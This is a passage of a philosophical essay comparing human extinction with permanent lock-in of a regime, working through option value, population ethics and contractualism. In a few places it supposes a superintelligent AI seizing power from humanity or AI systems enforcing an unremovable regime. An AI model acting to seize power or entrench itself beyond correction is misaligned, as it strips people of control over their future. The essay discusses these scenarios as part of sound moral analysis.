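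In January 2026 MacAskill and Assadi wrote in *Beyond Existential Risk* that lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. They consider AGI-enforced institutions and the division of space the two most plausible mechanisms. These are judgements, because nobody has observed a civilisation after AGI and no set of past cases could supply a frequency. The comparison also isn't numerical, so a reader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 20% could both accept it and still disagree widely about how likely lock-in is.

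## Do extinction and lock-in foreclose correction in the same sense?

Because no later generation corrects an inherited mistake after extinction or under a permanent lock-in, someone might argue that both wrong future people in the same way:

1. Ending all future correction wrongs future people.
2. Extinction ends all future correction.
3. Permanent lock-in ends all future correction.
4. Therefore, extinction and permanent lock-in wrong future people in the same way.

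The first premise holds only if future people lose something when correction ends, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything. It also requires that the end of correction be wrong in itself, rather than a reason to expect that something bad will continue. The premise about extinction holds only if a mistake still calls for correction once everyone it affected is gone. The premise about lock-in holds only if the regime never falls and blocks every kind of correction. A regime that fixed only the official religion might let people revise their views on medicine or the treatment of animals.

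Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes too far, because they establish at most that extinction and lock-in have one wrong in common. Suppose that ending a violinist's career wrongs her. Killing her and crushing her hands both do this, but killing her also takes away everything else she would have done, while crushing her hands leaves her to live with the injury.

Someone might defend the premise about extinction by appealing to what Knutzen (2023) calls Unfinished Business, the idea that it would be unfortunate if humanity died out soon because important work would remain undone. That work could include correcting inherited mistakes. But this is a reason to regret extinction, and people can regret an unfinished task without thinking that anyone has a complaint about it.

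### What makes a change irreversible?

Most writing about irreversible decisions comes from environmental law and economics. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something narrower, such as a large change that would be enormously expensive to undo. Developers can sometimes return land to its original state, and foresters can replant a forest, so Sunstein suggests that reversibility often depends on how much restoration costs.

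After extinction, nobody is left to reverse the outcome. Under lock-in, the difficulty of reversing it depends on who wants the change. If a council of ten can amend a world government's constitution, its members could change the regime by holding a meeting, while their subjects might be unable to change it at all. Extinction and this regime are therefore both irreversible only if "irreversible" means that reversal is very unlikely.

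In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable when something can be done about it, but not enough. A revolution might restore free government after ten thousand years of dictatorship, but it would do nothing for the people who lived and died under the dictators. Some of the harm of a lock-in is therefore irreparable even if the lock-in ends.

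Economists often worry instead that an early decision may remove an option before anyone knows what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea for natural resources in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In an example Sunstein takes from Arrow and Fisher, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they wait, they may learn more about what the forest is worth before it is too late to preserve it. The advantage of being able to act on later information is the option value of waiting. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

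Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate the idea with a wild relative of maize from the mountains of western Mexico, which breeders might use to produce perennial maize. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion if developers clear the land and $0.763 billion if nobody does. Preserving the land for now still has an option value of $0.328 billion, because the plant might prove more valuable than expected. Developers should therefore wait unless the immediate benefits of clearing the land exceed those of preserving it by at least $0.328 billion.

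Suppose the founders of a world government face a similar choice between making their constitution permanent now and leaving it open to amendment, and that history has two periods. The first period is worth 10 if the constitution is permanent and 9 if it is open, because people spend time arguing about amendments. In the second period, keeping the constitution is worth 10 if it is sound, which has an 80% chance, and 0 if it contains a grave mistake, which has a 20% chance. Replacing it would be worth 6 either way.

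| Founders' choice | First period | Second period if sound | Second period if mistaken | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it permanent | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Leave it open, but people learn nothing new | 9 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Leave it open, and people discover any mistake | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18.2 |

If people learn nothing new, they should keep the constitution, because it has an expected value of 8 in the second period and a replacement is worth only 6. If they are sure to discover any mistake, they can keep a sound constitution and replace a bad one, which raises the expected value of the second period to 9.2. The option value is therefore 1.2. This exceeds the 1 point the founders give up by allowing amendments, so they should allow them. If arguments about amendments reduced the value by 2 points, permanence would be better.

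Now suppose that humanity dies out after the first period. Compared with a society that can correct its constitution, it loses 9.2 points, made up of the 8 that people would have gained from living under the constitution unchanged and the 1.2 that correction would have added. Lock-in loses only the 1.2. Ending correction therefore causes the same loss in both cases, which gives the equivalence argument some support. But on these figures, that loss is the whole second-period loss from lock-in and only about an eighth of the loss from extinction.

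Founders who calculate option value in advance would see no difference between permanent lock-in and extinction, but their calculation leaves out what people in the locked-in world know. Fisher and Hanemann explain that option value is the value of information to someone who has kept the option open. People who discover a mistake in a permanent constitution cannot use what they have learned, and they may suffer more for knowing it. After extinction, nobody is left to discover the mistake.

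A common argument for preventing extinction also relies on option value. If people today cannot tell whether humanity's future will be good, they can keep humanity going and let better-informed generations decide. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an article on an effective altruism website, argues that this option value is small. One reason to agree is that the option has value only if later generations have both the power and the will to use it. Under a cruel regime that nobody could remove, humanity would survive but the option would be worthless.

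"Irreversible" can also describe the loss of something with no substitute. Sunstein thinks this is what many people mean when they mourn an extinct species. They value tigers differently from money, so no payment would replace the tigers. He adds that this doesn't make tigers infinitely valuable, since people still trade irreplaceable things against other goods. Human extinction would be irreversible in this sense because it would end every human language, tradition and friendship. A lock-in might also destroy religions or ways of governing that nobody could recreate, though a regime could leave most of culture alone, depending on what it had fixed.

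### Is irreversibility bad in itself?

On one interpretation that Sunstein considers, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier" that makes a serious harm worse. An irreversible change calls for a special policy only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter, and losing a wisdom tooth usually isn't. People sometimes want to give up their freedom to change course. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and a country may adopt a constitution partly to restrain its later governments.

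If irreversibility only makes an outcome worse by prolonging it, the equivalence argument depends on what is prolonged. Lock-in prolongs the time people live under bad rule, while extinction prolongs the absence of people. On the total view, both losses grow with time. On many person-affecting views, however, the absence of future people harms nobody, so prolonging it adds no harm.

Even when option value is counted, irreversibility is only an amplifier, because permanence is bad only for what it might preserve. In the founders' example, permanence lowers expected value by 1.2 points even though the constitution is probably sound. All of this loss comes from the chance that the constitution is mistaken and that people would otherwise have replaced it. If the founders knew it was sound, or knew that nobody would ever notice a mistake, there would be no loss.

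A comparison of two imaginary societies can help show whether irreversibility is bad apart from such effects. Both live under the same mistaken constitution for a million years. A majority could amend it at any time in the first society, while robots would stop any amendment in the second. Nobody in either society notices the mistake, so nobody tries to correct it. Every life in the first society has a counterpart in the second that goes equally well, so it is hard to see why the second outcome would be worse. Members of the second society might still have a complaint, because someone has taken away a power they ought to have, even though they never tried to use it. If so, making a constitution irreversible can wrong people without making the outcome worse. Extinction cannot wrong later generations in this way because it leaves nobody under anyone's power.

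### Who is left with the mistake?

Suppose a school's textbook contains a serious error. The authorities could close the school, or keep it open and forbid teachers to correct the book. The error stays in the book either way. Closing the school means no more pupils learn the error, but the children who would have gone there get no lessons, whereas keeping it open means every new class learns the error.

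Correction requires a mistake, somebody who can find and fix it, and usually somebody who benefits from the change. Extinction removes these people, but it also ends the practice that needed correcting. If a constitution allowed slavery, for example, extinction would leave no slaves. Lock-in would leave the slaves, and perhaps many people who know that slavery is wrong, but take away their power to abolish it. It is odd to say here that extinction prevents the correction of slavery, because it also removes the reason for correcting it.

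A defender of the equivalence argument could reply that correction means more than removing particular wrongs. It might include the whole process by which people discover better ways to live, which extinction certainly ends. But the premise about lock-in is harder to accept on this broader meaning, because many lock-ins leave a good deal of correction possible. A regime with a fixed constitution, for example, might still allow centuries of progress in science, art and personal relationships. On the narrower meaning, extinction often removes the need for correction along with the chance of it. The argument seems stronger than it is because "correction" can change meaning between premises.

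Extinction and many harmful lock-ins both reduce the chance that later people will reach a better future. That could make both outcomes bad, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a complaint. It's possible that only one of them wrongs future people.

Some cases fall between extinction and lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as people conserve giant pandas. If the AI kept ten thousand people, the loss of value could be almost as great as from extinction, but each generation would have ten thousand people who had reason to object and might want their freedom back.

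Extinction and lock-in also differ in what prevents correction. Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. The lock-in under the founders' constitution lasts only because each new council declines to use the amendment clause. Later councillors therefore share responsibility for the lock-in with the founders, and could end it. If AI systems enforced the constitution and nobody could switch them off, the people who built them would bear much more of the responsibility.

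### How long would a lock-in last?

Suppose that a regime has a constant chance h of ending each year, that it never returns once it has ended, and that humanity lasts for T years after the regime takes power. When h is small, the chance that the regime still rules after t years is exp(−ht). Averaging this over all T years gives the expected share of the future that people spend locked in:

(1 − exp(−hT)) / (hT)

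If humanity has a million years ahead of it, small differences in the yearly chance of escape have enormous effects.

| Yearly chance of escape | Expected share of the future spent locked in | Chance that the regime lasts all million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 95% | 90% |

Greaves's dictatorship, which leaves a small chance of escape, would be more durable than any of these. A 1% chance of escape over a million years is about 1 in 100 million each year, and on average the dictatorship would last for 99.5% of that time.

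If the regime had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year, it would last a thousand years on average. On the total view, that might matter very little compared with the 999,000 years that followed. But about forty generations would live under it, and most of those people would never see any prospect of change. A woman born in its second century has the same life whether the regime falls long after her death or never falls. So the strength of her complaint may not depend on how long the regime lasts, even though how bad the outcome is overall depends heavily on it.

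The chance of escape may also not be constant. If rulers reached the "lock-in escape velocity" described in MacAskill's Forethought essay, h, the annual chance that the regime falls, would decline over time. Suppose h starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century. The total risk over all future time is then 0.001 × 100 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so the regime has an exp(−0.144), or 87%, chance of never falling. If h instead stayed at 1 in 1,000, the regime would be almost certain to fall within ten thousand years, though its subjects would notice little difference in the first few decades.

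A footnote to the essay suggests another way to describe permanence, by modelling lock-in as an "absorbing state", which Forethought explains is a state that a system never leaves once it has entered. None of the regimes in the table fits this exactly, because each has some chance of ending. Extinction seems to fit much better, but even that depends on what counts as leaving the state.

### Could another civilisation follow extinction?

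MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop high intelligence, culture and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates put the chance that neither happens below about 25%.

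On these figures, preventing human extinction affects who lives in this part of the universe more than whether anyone does. If the replacement civilisations were as valuable as a human one, extinction would destroy a quarter of the value it seemed to destroy, which is the basis for MacAskill's example of a 75% reduction. If they were half as valuable, it would destroy 62.5%. If they were more than a third better, human extinction would increase the expected value of the future. The calculation leaves out any value lost before a new civilisation emerged, and it doesn't account for the people killed in the extinction.

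Both estimates are very uncertain. MacAskill himself warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If a disease killed only humans, another intelligent species might evolve from the surviving mammals, but a catastrophe that sterilised the Earth would leave nothing for one to evolve from.

Biologists also disagree about how easily intelligence evolves. According to the "hard-steps" model, human beings appeared only after a series of evolutionary steps that were each very unlikely in the time available, so technological life should be extremely rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no such steps. They suggest that human ancestors evolved when they did because changes in the Earth's environment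 successively made new forms of life possible. If they are right, another intelligent species would be more likely to evolve on Earth, and aliens would probably be more common, though neither a second intelligent species nor aliens would be guaranteed. Even if the hard steps were real, mammals that survived human extinction would already be past many of them.

If no new intelligent species evolves on Earth to take humanity's place, aliens may well not do so either, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, and that a new species and aliens each have a 90% chance of taking humanity's place if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that neither appears is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 41%, compared with 25% if the two were independent. MacAskill's estimate for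 aliens assumes that intelligence has not evolved again on Earth. That would be some evidence that intelligence is rare, so his estimate of 50% may be too high.

A new species would not restore the kind of correction the equivalence argument is about. It would not inherit human institutions, so it could not correct them, although it might learn from human mistakes if it found records of them. It would still have its own chance to work out how to live. A permanent regime could deny other species even that chance, and in that respect lock-in could close off more of the future than human extinction would. MacAskill notes that if an AI civilisation wiped out and replaced humanity, it would plausibly keep aliens from settling this region. A human regime that spread through space could do the same, and while it controlled the Earth it could stop any other species from building a civilisation there.

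## Is a permanent bad future better or worse than no future?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believes the second difference is much bigger, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead if 1% survive.

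Parfit seems to have been right that most people do not find human extinction uniquely bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted humanity to prevent its extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped people out and let them recover. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species.

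Some philosophers don't count the lost future. If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, they would say this was bad only because of the pain and the early deaths. If it instead persuaded everyone not to have children, and the last generation lived out contented lives, they would see nothing bad in humanity's end. Parfit would still regret that ending, because just as much of the future would be lost. A few philosophers think it would be better if there were no more people, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Most of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

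These disagreements also apply to lock-in. Someone who counts only pain and early death as bad would prefer an extinction that caused neither to any regime that made its subjects suffer, but would have to weigh a violent extinction against cruelty lasting thousands of generations.

### Where a locked-in world belongs

Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of the smaller war recover. Suppose instead that people survive but live under a permanent regime. To rank this outcome, imagine that a trillion people will live in the future whether or not humanity stays free, and that the welfare of a whole life is scored on a scale where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The average score is 50 if humanity stays free, 10 under a comfortable regime, 1 under a drab one, and −5 under a cruel one.

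On the total view, the free future is worth 50 trillion points, and extinction would lose all of them. The comfortable regime would lose 80% of that value, the drab regime 98% and the cruel regime 110%, so only the cruel regime is worse than extinction. If people had otherwise been certain to stay free, the comfortable regime would count as an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at her 90% threshold.

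These figures leave out the eight billion people alive today. Suppose each of them would lose 25 points by dying early. The total loss would be 0.2 trillion points, which is very little compared with 50 trillion. Including it lowers the average below which extinction is the better outcome from 0 to −0.2.

Parfit's smaller war can be measured on the same scale. If it kills 99% of people and the survivors recover fully, so that the later trillion people still live in freedom, the loss is also about 0.2 trillion points. The loss under the comfortable regime is 40 trillion, even if nobody dies when it takes power. On the total view, then, a bloodless takeover that left everyone with a decent life could be about 200 times as bad as a war that killed nearly eight billion people. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the total view. But Parfit used the same reasoning to argue that the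 difference between this war and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between this war and peace. Anyone who accepts his comparison because of the number of future lives has to explain why that reasoning doesn't apply here.

Philosophers argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, when people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead". In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) compares nuclear war with Soviet domination of the world. He concludes that if future people's lives would be worth living, their existence matters more than their freedom from Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

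A permanent regime removes that reassurance. In the example, if the cruel regime ruled only the first 1% of future people and the rest were free, the average would be 49.45 and survival would be far better than extinction, but if it ruled all of them, survival would be worse than extinction. For the comfortable regime, permanence lowers the average from 49.6 to 10, so McMahan's conclusion still holds on the total view, but by a much smaller margin.

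### Lives barely worth living

If the drab regime governed 60 trillion people instead of one trillion, its future would be worth 60 trillion points. The total view would then rank it above the free future, which is an instance of the repugnant conclusion.

One way to avoid it is to set a critical level above zero and subtract that level from the welfare of each life. With a critical level of 2, a life at 1 lowers the total by one point, even though the person living it has reason to be glad of it. The free future is then worth 48 trillion points, the comfortable regime 8 trillion, the drab regime −1 trillion and the cruel regime −7 trillion. The drab regime is now worse than extinction, and its total falls further the longer it lasts.

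Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a motive for using a critical level besides avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Although the level can seem arbitrary, it gives weight to long, unified lives. A single life with a welfare of 10 counts for more than two lives half as long with a welfare of 5 each, because the critical level is subtracted once instead of twice.

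Mogensen also discusses a version of the total view in which welfare has two dimensions. One is higher goods such as autonomy, artistic creativity and scientific understanding, and the other is simple pleasures. Any gain in the higher goods outweighs any amount of simple pleasure. If the drab regime supplied food and entertainment but none of the higher goods, no number of its subjects could make up for the loss of a free future, so this view avoids the repugnant conclusion. Yet the drab regime would still be better than extinction, because simple pleasures are better than nothing. Two people could therefore reject the repugnant conclusion for the same reason and still disagree about whether the drab regime is worse than no future.

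These totals count only people. Including animals could change the answer if a regime permanently fixed how people treat them. Suppose the comfortable regime had six farm animals per person, and each animal had a lifetime welfare of −2. Each person and their six animals would then have a combined welfare of 10 − 12 = −2, so on the total view the regime would be worse than extinction.

It is hard to say how realistic this is. Mogensen reports that American farmers raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of all farm animals, while the economists Norwood and Lusk conclude that chicken farms don't cause suffering on a large scale. Human extinction would also leave more room for wild animals, and there is just as much disagreement about whether their lives are worth living.

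### Averages and the past

The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the welfare of past people affects the ranking. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 5. If humanity died out now, the average would stay at 5. The comfortable regime would raise it to about 9.5, while the drab one would lower it to about 1.4 and the cruel one to about −4.1. Adding people raises the average if their average welfare is higher than that of the people who lived before them. On this view, extinction is therefore better than the drab regime but worse than the comfortable one.

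The answer changes if past lives were bad on average. Mogensen points out that most creatures in Earth's history with any welfare were wild animals, and that there are some reasons to fear their lives were bad on average. If past lives averaged −10, even the cruel regime would raise the average, so it would be better than extinction on the average view. Parfit argues against the average view with a similar case, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing and their tyrants truthfully promise that any children they have will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better if these people had children.

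Most population ethicists find this absurd, but other people may not. When Mogensen and several colleagues asked people to compare concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding unhappy people if this raised the average, even when the added people were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When asked an abstract question, they tended to say that adding such people was undesirable. The concrete judgements give the average view some support, but it is hard to accept a view that can recommend creating miserable lives because the suffering of dinosaurs lowered the average.

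### When happy lives don't count

On a person-affecting view with the Asymmetry, the prospect of happy future people is no reason to prefer survival, but the prospect of miserable ones is a reason against it. If nobody under the comfortable or the drab regime has a life not worth living, then neither regime is better or worse than extinction as far as future people are concerned. The same is true of the free future, although it has fifty times as much welfare as the drab one. The cruel regime is worse than extinction, since most of its subjects have lives not worth living.

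But the drab regime's average of 1 could include many miserable people, such as 100 billion at −35 alongside 900 billion at 5. Under the Asymmetry, the happy people count for nothing and the miserable ones count against the outcome, so extinction seems better. Extinction would also seem better than the free future if even a few of its people were miserable, and some philosophers have rejected the Asymmetry for this reason.

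Mogensen argues that someone who accepts the Asymmetry doesn't have to reason this way. He compares three small worlds, which are given names here.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed seems better than Modest, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If Alone were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Modest. But Modest only adds two people with lives worth living to Alone, which doesn't make things worse according to the Asymmetry. So Alone is not better than Mixed, even though Mixed contains someone whose life is not worth living. Good lives can therefore offset bad ones without making the outcome better. If this is right, the drab regime with 100 billion miserable subjects need not be worse than extinction.

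But good lives can cancel out benefits in the same way. Suppose Afryea could exist alone with a welfare of 5, Afryea could have 6 and Beom-seok 1, or both could have 5. Both having 5 is better than 6 and 1, because the total is higher and they are equally well off. But it is not better than Afryea alone at 5, because it only adds a good life. So 6 and 1 can't be better than Afryea alone either, even though Afryea gains. By the same reasoning, if survival also brings a trillion neutral lives, the good of keeping today's eight billion people alive might not make it better than extinction, a result few people drawn to the Asymmetry would welcome.

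Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, takes a different view of mixed populations. She discusses a case in which people could settle a distant planet where most inhabitants would be happy and a smaller number miserable. She thinks settling it would be permissible, because each possible settler would face a favourable gamble, but that the resulting world would be worse than one in which the planet stayed empty. The mixed version of the drab regime also offers each future person a favourable gamble, with a 90% chance of a life at 5 and a 10% chance of a life at −35, which is worth slightly more than nothing on average. So on Roberts's account, it could be permissible to let such a future happen even though extinction would be better.

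Her main target is the intuition that extinction is the worst possible outcome. McMahan defends this intuition in a 2024 paper, using a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes them as happy as they can be but also infertile. If this is bad, it can't be because of what happens to the people who take the pill. McMahan infers that it is bad because people who could have had good lives will never exist.

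Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter morally, but thinks only some of their losses do. She suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. If everyone takes the pill, the children it prevents never exist, so on her view their absence doesn't make that outcome worse.

Roberts's principle implies that lock-in can be worse than extinction even for people whose lives are well worth living. Under this principle, adding happy people is neutral only if they would not have been happier in any other available outcome. Suppose the founders of the comfortable regime could have left its constitution open, and the same people would then have been born and averaged 50 instead of 10. They lose an average of 40 points each in a world where they exist, so the losses count, and the regime is worse than extinction as far as these people are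 concerned. If an open constitution would have led to different people being born, nobody loses anything and the addition is neutral again. Since a change of regime soon changes who is born, the losses would mostly fall on the first few generations.

McMahan admits, in a passage that Roberts quotes, that his explanation has its own difficulty. If there is only a weak reason to create a happy person, there is less reason to prevent extinction than many people think, but if the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

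Roberts's neutral position about extinction may have more supporters than philosophers assume. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports three surveys in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Even more participants might have been neutral if the surveys had specified, as Glover's case does, that everyone now alive would live out a happy life.

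### When suffering counts for more

Negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering affects how good an outcome is, so applying it requires knowing how much suffering each average includes. Suppose a life under any of the three regimes contains 20 points of suffering and a free life contains 10, with happiness making up the rest. The three regimes are then equally bad, the free future is half as bad, and extinction is better than all four. A regime that drugged its subjects so that nobody ever suffered would be better than the free future and as good as extinction.

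In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism implies it would be good to kill everyone painlessly, since everyone would otherwise suffer at some point. Mogensen notes that this argument leaves out animals, and that human extinction might not reduce total suffering in the world once they are counted. Still, few philosophers today accept negative utilitarianism.

A milder view, on which suffering counts for more than happiness, has wider appeal. If each point of suffering counts double, a free life with 60 points of happiness and 10 of suffering is worth 40, so the free future is much better than extinction. A life under the comfortable regime, with 30 points of happiness and 20 of suffering, is worth −10, so the regime is worse than extinction. The result for the regime depends on how much happiness and suffering make up its average welfare of 10. With 12 points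 of happiness and 2 of suffering, a life would be worth 8 and the regime would be better than extinction.

The table compares the four futures with extinction on each view, leaving out the people alive today and counting no animals in the future.

| View | Free (50) | Comfortable (10) | Drab (1) | Cruel (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| Critical level of 2 | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
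| Average, if past lives averaged 5 | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Average, if past lives averaged −10 | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Person-affecting with the Asymmetry, if only the cruel regime's subjects have bad lives | Neither | Neither | Neither | Worse |
| Suffering counts double | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Only suffering counts | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

### If goodness has a ceiling but badness has no floor

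Nobody choosing today would know which of these futures lay ahead, so the probability of each matters. On the total view, if survival could lead only to the free future or the cruel regime, the cruel regime would have to be more than about 91% likely for extinction to be better in expectation. The threshold is this high only because the free future is assumed to be ten times as good as the cruel regime is bad.

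Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all very happy and free, with almost no suffering. Most people would not trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One explanation is that the utopia is already close to the best possible future, no matter how many more galaxies people might settle.

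A limit on badness is much harder to believe in. The essay describes an "infernotopia" in which someone has used all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings alive in excruciating pain. Suppose the only way to prevent this is a technology that has probability p of painlessly ending civilisation before the suffering starts, but otherwise leads to ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is better only when p is above 0.9. (The essay has "less than 0.1", which must be a slip.) Someone who thought that badness levelled off would accept a much lower p, because a bigger infernotopia would be hardly any worse.

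If goodness has an upper limit but badness has no limit, a small chance of a terrible lock-in can outweigh a large chance of a good future. If the best possible future is worth 1 and an infernal regime is worth −1,000,000, any chance of the regime above about one in a million gives humanity's survival a negative expected value, even if the future is otherwise certain to be as good as possible. The essay's own figures are far more extreme. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, and somebody could in principle fill all of them with suffering. If a single happy solar system is already close to the upper limit of goodness, a chance of more than one in 10²² is enough to make the expected value negative.

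MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the theory, not as a case for ending humanity. A view on which such a tiny probability outweighs an almost certain paradise is probably mistaken. Even people who accept the view don't have to aim for extinction, since they could try to make the worst lock-ins less likely or less bad.

Parfit had rejected an earlier version of the same idea. In that version, happiness has a ceiling within each period of history, while the badness of lives not worth living has no limit. He imagined a future in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, and everyone else lives very well. Suppose ten billion people are enough to reach a ceiling of 100 points per century, and each wretched life subtracts 1 point. If a thousand groups of ten billion live in a thousand different centuries, history is worth 1,000 × (100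 − 1) = 99,000 points. If they all live in the same century, it is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 points, even though the lives are the same and only their dates differ. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and said he could not believe it.

A theory can avoid his objection by adding up all the welfare in history, good and bad, before it applies the ceiling. The rare wretched lives then barely affect an enormous positive total, and it doesn't matter when they occur. But the argument about infernal regimes still applies, because an infernal future has a negative total and nothing limits how negative it can be. Dropping the ceiling on goodness would restore some balance, but tiny chances of an extremely good future could then justify almost any risk.

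### Losses other than welfare

Parfit thought that people who care little about the sum of happiness could still agree with him about the two wars. They care most about progress in science, the arts and morality, including progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Extinction would end all three. A permanent regime might let science and the arts continue, but one that fixed an unjust constitution would end progress towards a just world. On this view, the comfortable regime could be a large loss however high its subjects' welfare was, but it would still be better than extinction as long as something worth achieving remained.

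That last step is open to doubt if achievements should be averaged rather than added up. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career as a director might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*, because his later films, though real achievements, fall below the standard he had set. Similarly, a regime under which people lived comfortably and attempted nothing difficult could lower the standard of human achievement for as long as it lasted. Someone who judged history this way might prefer it to end early. But many people would find it harsh to judge even a film director this way, so it seems odd to judge a species like this.

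The philosopher Johann Frick gives a reason to care about humanity's survival that doesn't depend on adding up value. He argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that someone who recognises this value will want humanity to continue. Similarly, someone who loves a forest wants it to last but doesn't necessarily want more forests. Frick's view would explain how someone can accept the Asymmetry and still regret extinction, and why people who want humanity to survive for a long time don't usually want the largest possible population.

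On Frick's account, a locked-in humanity seems to keep much of what extinction would destroy, since people and their capacities survive, but it may not keep all of it. If people are valuable partly because they can recognise an injustice and decide to end it, a regime that never lets them act on that judgement leaves them with a capacity they can't fully use. A regime that designed its subjects to approve of everything it did would remove the capacity itself. Humanity would then survive biologically but lose much of what Frick thinks makes it worth preserving.

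Mogensen doubts that Frick's account gives much support to survival. G. A. Cohen, whose defence of preserving valuable things resembles Frick's, limits it to things that are valuable on the whole, and he excludes unjust social arrangements even if they have some good in them. Humanity may not pass this test. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. If the cruel regime lasted for a trillion lives, the case against humanity would be much stronger, so Frick's account probably can't make that future better than extinction. The account gives more support to survival under the drab regime, where total welfare is close to zero and a modest value in humanity itself could make survival better than extinction.

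Samuel Scheffler argues that if people alive now knew humanity was about to die out, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what they do, even if they could expect to live out their own lives. Valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and nearly everything people value, from singing to friendship to family celebrations, depends on there being people. In his essay on nuclear war, McMahan made the related point that people rely on later generations to finish their projects and carry on their culture, so many activities would lose their meaning if people expected to be the last generation.

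McMahan adds that the development of a culture may have value of its own. He compares extinction with a decision not to settle a second planet when settling it would double the number of future people. Each prevents about the same number of future lives, but extinction seems much worse, perhaps because it also ends the development of human culture. A regime that stopped its culture from developing would cause part of this loss without killing anyone.

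A permanent regime would protect some present projects more than others. A researcher seeking a cure for cancer could expect others to continue the work, and a composer could hope for audiences in a thousand years. But a permanent dictatorship would be much like extinction for someone who had spent a lifetime campaigning for the right to vote, because nobody would ever complete the task. It might be harder to bear than extinction, since the people the campaign was meant to help would still be there. However, people can only be discouraged by a lock-in they know about. If the rulers kept its permanence secret, campaigners might keep working as hopefully as before, and Scheffler's argument would imply no loss in their lives, although they could never succeed.

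## Whom does extinction wrong, and whom does lock-in wrong?

A future can be bad without wronging anyone, so ranking extinction and lock-in by value doesn't settle whom either would wrong. Philosophers who ask this question often start from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory of what people owe to one another. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suppose a town is deciding whether to let drivers speed through residential streets. A pedestrian can object that speeding puts her at risk of injury, while a driver can object only that a speed limit would delay him by a few minutes. Her objection is stronger, so drivers who speed act wrongly, and they wrong her even if they never hit her.

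Scanlon counts only objections that people have on their own behalf. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, repeats Scanlon's example of a plan to destroy the Grand Canyon and build a theme park. Someone could object to losing the chance to enjoy the canyon, but not on the ground that the canyon is valuable in itself. Contractualists also usually compare objections one person at a time, so they don't add up many people's headaches to outweigh one person's agony.

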